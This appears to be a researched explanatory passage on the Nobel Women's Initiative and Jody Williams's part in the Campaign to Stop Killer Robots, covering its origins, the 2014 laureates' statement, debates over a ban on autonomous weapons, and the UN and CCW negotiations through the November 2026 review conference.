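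Goose doubted that the campaign could stop armies from making weapons more autonomous, so he wanted governments to agree that a human must always be meaningfully involved in deciding when to target and fire. He expected the moral argument to persuade more people than the legal ones, because most people are revolted by the idea of a machine deciding to kill. He said it was both "a disadvantage and a big advantage" that the weapons did not yet exist. Paul Hannon of Mines Action Canada emphasised the advantage in the group's *Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013), saying the landmine ban had taught campaigners not to wait for a global crisis.

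The launch statement called for a complete ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. It first quoted Williams, who said that letting machines make life-or-death decisions in battle "crosses a fundamental moral line", and it listed her first among the spokespeople. Williams was the campaign's best-known public figure, but Human Rights Watch managed it day to day through its employee Wareham, the campaign's coordinator.

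### The experts who came first

Wareham's introduction to the campaign's handbook, *Campaigners Kit* (Hunt, 2020), names roboticists and artificial intelligence experts, not Williams, as the first to raise the alarm. Sharkey, of the University of Sheffield, had been trying to interest journalists since 2007. In 2009 he and three other academics, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow, founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. They wrote academic papers and called for international action. Sharkey told the London conference that it had felt like "shouting down a wind tunnel" most of the time.

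The political scientist Charli Carpenter had been studying that silence since 2007. In a preview of her book *'Lost' Causes*, on the academic blog Duck of Minerva, she writes that academics had been raising the issue since 2004 and that established disarmament groups had turned down chances to join calls for a ban. In 2009 many of their leading figures seemed amused by the subject when she or others asked them about it. One said: "You don't need a norm for science fiction." As late as spring 2011, when Williams's article came out, no campaigning organisation had formally taken up autonomous weapons. (Carpenter treats the academics' committee as a group trying to persuade such organisations, not as one of them.)

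Carpenter's explanation is that a few well-connected organisations act as gatekeepers. Smaller groups look to them to decide which causes are serious. The gatekeepers' influence comes mainly from their position among other groups, governments and international bodies. When choosing causes, they consider an issue's merits, who is promoting it and how it would affect their relationships with others. In late 2011 the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross acknowledged in a speech that autonomous weapons raised ethical problems. Then Human Rights Watch called for a ban, and other groups quickly followed. The opening of Carpenter's article for World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy* leaves out the Red Cross and presents Human Rights Watch alone as the turning point.

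Article 36 demanded a ban in March 2012, eight months before *Losing Humanity* was published, and the seven groups met a month before it appeared, so they were not simply reacting to the report. But Human Rights Watch had interviewed Sharkey for it on 6 September, so by the October meeting the other groups could have known that the largest organisation in the field was committed. That commitment probably persuaded them more than the finished report did.

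The delay may have had other causes. By 2011 drones had become a public controversy, which made autonomous weapons easier to imagine, and the treaty on cluster munitions was finished, so experienced campaigners had time for a new issue. Wareham's remark about resources supports the second explanation. When a reader of the blog raised both points, Carpenter agreed that such factors can matter, and said that the perceived link between drones and autonomous weapons had helped determine how the newer issue rose. But a shortage of staff does not explain why people laughed at the idea in 2009, evidently because they did not yet believe in the problem.

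Carpenter does not discuss Williams in the preview, but Carpenter's theory helps explain what Williams contributed. The academics knew far more about robots than Williams did and had started earlier, but they were outsiders to the disarmament groups. Williams had a Nobel Prize for banning a weapon, twenty years of friendships in those groups, and a husband at the most important organisation. Her kitchen conversation may have contributed more than her article, which added little to what the experts had already said, though the only detailed account of that conversation is her own.

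### The initiative and its chair

The initiative was formally a founding member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, whose 2014 *Nobel laureates call for killer robots ban* described it as "a co-founder". But the campaign's accounts of the New York meeting list organisations but not their representatives, and none mentions a decision by the initiative's board.

Most of the evidence suggests that the initiative followed Williams, its chair, in taking up killer robots. The launch statement lists each steering committee member's relevant work, and the only work on autonomous weapons it lists for the initiative is Williams's article, which she had written under her own name for an academic journal. In the 2014 podcast, she described starting the campaign with Goose. When the interviewer turned to the initiative, she talked about its delegations and a campaign against rape and gender violence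 in conflict, which she thought it had helped to launch in May 2011, but she did not mention killer robots. The initiative's late 2014 profile of her, *Meet Jody Williams, Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, treats the cause as part of her personal "quest for disarmament" and names the initiative only as one of the coalition's members.

The campaign against sexual violence was central to the Nobel Women's Initiative's work, and several titles in *Annual & Thematic Reports*, a list on its website, concern sexual violence in war. One title concerns militarism, and none mentions autonomous weapons.

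The other laureates may well have discussed the campaign and approved of it. They made up the board, and opposing a new kind of weapon fitted what they had been saying about militarism since 2007. They would probably not have needed a formal vote, since Williams was the chair. She also had a practical reason to involve the initiative, because only groups and associations could join the coalition. The initiative gave her a seat on the steering committee that did not depend on Human Rights Watch.

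## What the initiative has done in the campaign since 2013

### The laureates' statement of May 2014

The initiative's main contribution after the launch was a joint statement by winners of the Nobel Peace Prize. It released the statement in Ottawa on 12 May 2014, the day before CCW members were due to open their first meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva. Fourteen people and six organisations signed it, according to Stop Killer Robots' press release *Time for international action on killer robots* (2014).

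The laureates endorsed the campaign's goal of a preemptive ban on weapons that would select and attack targets on their own, and urged a public debate about their ethics. They called developing such weapons "unconscionable", as the Nobel Women's Initiative's *Nobel Peace Laureates Call For Preemptive Ban on “Killer Robots”* (2014) reported. They feared a new arms race, and thought that leaving killing to machines might make it easier to go to war and shift more of the suffering onto civilians. Williams had been making much the same arguments since 2011.

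All seven of the initiative's full members at the time signed: Williams, Mairead Maguire, Betty Williams, Rigoberta Menchú Tum, Shirin Ebadi, Leymah Gbowee and Tawakkol Karman. They made up about half of the individual signatories. The six organisations that signed included the International Campaign to Ban Landmines and two members of the new coalition, Pugwash and Amnesty International. Roughly half of all the signatories were therefore part of the campaign or closely linked to it.

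The other half of the signatories probably had more influence with diplomats. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots listed Archbishop Desmond Tutu and four former presidents: Lech Walesa of Poland, Oscar Arias Sánchez of Costa Rica, F.W. de Klerk of South Africa and José Ramos-Horta of Timor-Leste. De Klerk had led a country that built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. The Nobel Women's Initiative was well placed to ask them to sign because it had more laureates among its leaders than any other founding group.

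The initiative submitted the statement to the Geneva meeting as an open letter, according to the Arms Control Association's *Autonomous Weapons Stir Geneva Debate*, and Williams presented it when she addressed the delegates. It had no formal standing there, but campaigners could speak in the main sessions and had sent a 40-person delegation.

Its clearest effects were on publicity and on the campaign's case. The Canadian broadcaster Global News covered it. When CCW members met again that November, the coalition cited the 20 laureates as a sign of growing support, alongside scientists, companies and religious leaders (Stop Killer Robots' *Statement to the CCW annual meeting, 13-14 November* (2014)). In December, Nobel Peace laureates meeting in Rome repeated the call for a ban in a declaration. Stop Killer Robots still mentioned Nobel laureates among its supporters in a statement to the UN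 in 2025.

It is much harder to find a government that changed its position because of the statement. Six months before the laureates signed, CCW members had already agreed to hold the meeting. Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Pakistan and the Vatican called for a ban in Geneva, but Egypt's delegate argued from experience with earlier weapons, and there is no sign that any of the five was responding to the laureates. In November the members agreed to hold another meeting in 2015, which the French chairman had already recommended and many delegations had requested.

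### The steering committee and Williams's public role

In May 2014 the initiative was one of nine organisations on the coalition's steering committee. The press release for the Geneva meeting gives an idea of how they divided the work. The initiative supplied the laureates' statement, and Human Rights Watch wrote a 26-page report on killer robots and human rights. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control collected the signatures of 272 experts, Mines Action Canada prepared a memo on the blinding laser ban, and the Dutch group PAX published a list of eight objections to the weapons.

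The release quotes Williams first, as a laureate "of the Nobel Women's Initiative". But it lists five press contacts, from Human Rights Watch, WILPF, Article 36, the robot arms control committee and PAX, and none from the initiative. This suggests that the initiative's role was to provide a famous speaker, while other groups handled the research and daily press work. Williams kept speaking for the campaign for years, including at a UN press conference in October 2019.

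The initiative also publicised the work of a younger campaigner in *Meet Liz O'Sullivan, USA*, an interview with a former head of data operations at Clarifai, an American maker of image recognition software. In late 2018 O'Sullivan began to suspect that a project in a windowless room at the company would contribute to autonomous weapons. She wrote the chief executive a three-page letter asking him to promise that this would never happen. By her account, he announced that he was willing to sell the technology to the government for such weapons, and she resigned. She then joined the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and went with disarmament experts to explain to diplomats how the software works.

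The interview appeared in the initiative's yearly series for the 16 Days of Activism, an international campaign against violence towards women. It gave readers a technical insider's view that the laureates could not provide. At the end, the initiative directs readers to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, "endorsed by Nobel peace laureate Jody Williams", but does not mention that it helped to found the coalition. This strange omission supports the impression that staff thought of the cause as Williams's.

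The Nobel Women's Initiative says little about autonomous weapons in its accounts of itself. Its list of highlights leaves out even the 2014 statement. Its press releases from February to July 2026 were about Syria, Iran, Ukraine, Afghanistan and its gathering in Nairobi.

The initiative still takes some interest in disarmament. In June 2025 its *Nobel Laureates Back the Ban on Antipersonnel Landmines* publicised an appeal by 100 Nobel laureates to Finland, Poland and the Baltic states to stay in the Mine Ban Treaty. Williams was again the laureate it quoted. The appeal had five times as many signatories as the 2014 statement, but all five countries left the treaty.

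### The feminist case and the all-male panel

In a June 2014 article for *Foreign Policy*, Williams wrote that killer robots were "not a gendered issue", because like everything in war they would affect women and men alike. This is slightly at odds with the initiative's view that women suffer much of the harm of war while men make most of the decisions, though her complaint was about the decision-making.

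The initiative's general objection to militarism applies to autonomous weapons. In the initiative's profile of her, Williams said that security does not come from "arming our country to the teeth". But this objection also applies to armed drones and long-range missiles, so it does not explain why autonomy in particular should worry feminists.

Other feminists in the coalition, especially at WILPF, have made a more specific case. An autonomous weapon has to identify threats from sensor data, and a person's apparent sex is an easy clue to use. If programmers treat men of fighting age as probable fighters, the weapon will kill male civilians because they are men. Image recognition software has also made more mistakes with women and with darker-skinned people, so they could face a higher risk of misidentification. Better training data might largely solve the recognition problem, but it would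 not protect male civilians, because a weapon that identified men perfectly would still treat those of fighting age as probable fighters.

The question of who makes the decisions came up at the 2014 meeting. The organisers had invited 18 experts to speak on technology, ethics, law and military operations, and all 18 were men. They included the chair and vice-chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, one of the coalition's founding members.

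According to Williams's article, officials privately told several men in the campaign that there had been "no suitable women to fill the slots". Norway was the only government to protest officially. It cited Security Council resolution 1325, which calls for more women at every level of decision-making about conflict, and pointed out that the campaign had found women for its own events on the same subjects. The campaign also protested, joined by one of the male experts. Officials replied that a woman from one of the delegations had at least moderated a panel.

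The organisers' explanation was weak. They could have invited Mary Cummings, who ran a laboratory on humans and autonomy at Duke University, without seeming to favour a ban, because she was not a campaigner. The Arms Control Association's report on the meeting quotes her as wanting "a debate based on facts, not fear".

WILPF and Article 36 led the campaign's response. WILPF brought the coalition's women together to plan how to get more of them heard, according to Stop Killer Robots' review of the year, *2014* (2014). Article 36 drew up a list of men who promised not to speak on all-male panels about disarmament, and more than three dozen signed within days. Other members compiled lists of women experts so that governments could no longer say they did not know any. Williams's article brought the dispute to a wider audience, but she credited the practical work to other groups and did not mention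 the initiative taking part.

### Objections to a ban

Some governments and experts at the 2014 meeting thought the campaign was asking for the wrong thing, or asking too soon. The American delegation called talk of a ban "premature". Its head, Stephen Townley, said people were still imagining a humanoid machine choosing its own targets in a busy city, when they should be looking at where the technology was going. The roboticist Ron Arkin thought even agreement on what "autonomy" meant was still a long way off.

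Campaigners answered that waiting was the mistake governments had made with landmines. Michael Møller, then head of the UN office in Geneva, said when he opened the meeting that international law too often responds only after atrocities have happened. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers showed that governments could act earlier.

The American objection has weakened over time, but so has part of the campaign's case. In 2014 the coalition said that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. By November 2026, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists were saying that armed drones able to strike targets independently had appeared in some conflicts, though not widely. A ban adopted now would no longer be fully preemptive. Campaigners would have to persuade armies to give up weapons they had begun to use, which is closer to what the landmine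 campaign had to do.

A more serious objection is that machines might obey the laws of war better than people do. Arkin has long argued that a robot has no fear or anger and need not fire first to protect itself, so it could wait to confirm its target. If he is right, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths.

O'Sullivan replied that artificial intelligence is "very brittle". A model trained on a million photographs of cats may do something unexpected when shown a dog, and war constantly produces situations that were not in the training data. Armies would also release these weapons in swarms, so one strange error could be repeated many times. Image recognition has improved enormously since she gave the interview, and few systems today would fail on her example. Her broader point holds up better, because an enemy will deliberately try to confuse the software, and tests before a war cannot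 cover every trick.

An argument based on errors can support a ban only while the errors last, so many campaigners rely more on the moral claim that a machine should never decide to kill a person, however accurate it is. Delegates in 2014 also identified this as a central ethical concern. The claim will not persuade people who care only about the number of civilians killed, but it would still apply if the software improved, because it rests on the view that a victim is owed a human decision.

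The objection that existing law is enough stems from the same disagreement. Matthew Waxman, a law professor and former official in the George W. Bush administration, said that many states considered the laws of war a "robust framework" for new technologies. Those laws already forbid indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, and most countries must check that new weapons are lawful. The campaign group Article 36 is named after that rule.

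Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator on unlawful killings, thought new legal concepts were necessary. The most promising was "meaningful human control" over each attack, which many delegations endorsed without agreeing on what it would require. Heyns's argument is stronger if human control matters in itself, because existing law mostly regulates whom an army may attack and how, and does not clearly require a person to make the choice. Waxman's is stronger if the aim is only to protect civilians, although it does not settle whom to punish when a weapon goes wrong.

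Finally, the countries most likely to build the weapons may refuse to join a treaty. Campaigners usually reply that the landmine ban influenced even countries that never joined it. But the major powers want autonomous weapons far more than they wanted mines, so disapproval would be less likely to sway them. A treaty could still restrain smaller armies, and companies in the countries that joined.

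### Votes in New York and the 2026 review conference

A few military powers have used the CCW's consensus rule to block treaty negotiations. In November 2023, CCW members agreed to spend up to 20 days over the next two years considering the "elements of an instrument", without deciding what kind of instrument it would be. Human Rights Watch (2024) pointed out that this did not require them to negotiate or adopt anything.

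Supporters of a treaty therefore also turned to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough to pass a resolution. On 2 December 2024 the Assembly adopted resolution 79/62, its second on the subject, by 166 votes to 3 with 15 abstentions, a record level of support according to Human Rights Watch (2024). Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre lists China, India, Israel, Iran, Türkiye and Ukraine among the countries that abstained. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland also abstained, and in 2025 all four gave notice that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. Countries that feel threatened by Russia are evidently reluctant to rule out either autonomous weapons or landmines.

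The resolution set up informal consultations in New York, which officials from 96 countries attended on 12 and 13 May 2025. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) describes the turnout as a sign of growing momentum. The consultations were the Assembly's first meeting on autonomous weapons. They let countries outside the CCW take part but had no authority to draft a treaty.

Later votes have been about as lopsided, though none of the resolutions obliged anybody to start negotiating. In November 2025 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, to ask the CCW to finish its work on the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). The year before, it had approved a resolution by 161 to 3 with 13 abstentions, as Klare reported in *UN Moves to Expand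 Autonomous Weapons Discussions*. In October 2026, 163 states voted in favour (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

The CCW's review conference in Geneva, from 16 to 21 November 2026, was supposed to settle that. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations under way by the end of the year. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed launching them at the conference. Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed one, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

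Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how delegates scaled back the proposal, which began as a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening they had added alternatives to most of its important words, and one qualified passage would have had the new agreement mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law. That passage weakened the text by drawing on the old argument that existing law was enough. On Friday and into the night, supporters gave up the word "protocol" and accepted an "instrument" whose legal force was undecided.

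At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions. The members adopted that version, which gives them until 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

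Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could take a more pessimistic view. One diplomat told Reuters that a protocol at least remained possible and that the deadline was short. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Løvold's harsh verdict is unsurprising, since he works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the wording largely supports it. Any one country can still block the instrument or insist that it not be binding.

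Løvold concluded that governments serious about a treaty would have to pursue it elsewhere. Paul Hannon, who had spoken for Mines Action Canada at the campaign's launch, agreed in a comment under the article that a treaty would not come through the CCW. The roughly 100 supportive governments could ask the General Assembly to open negotiations by majority vote, or one of them could invite the others to a separate conference, as Canada did for landmines in 1996.
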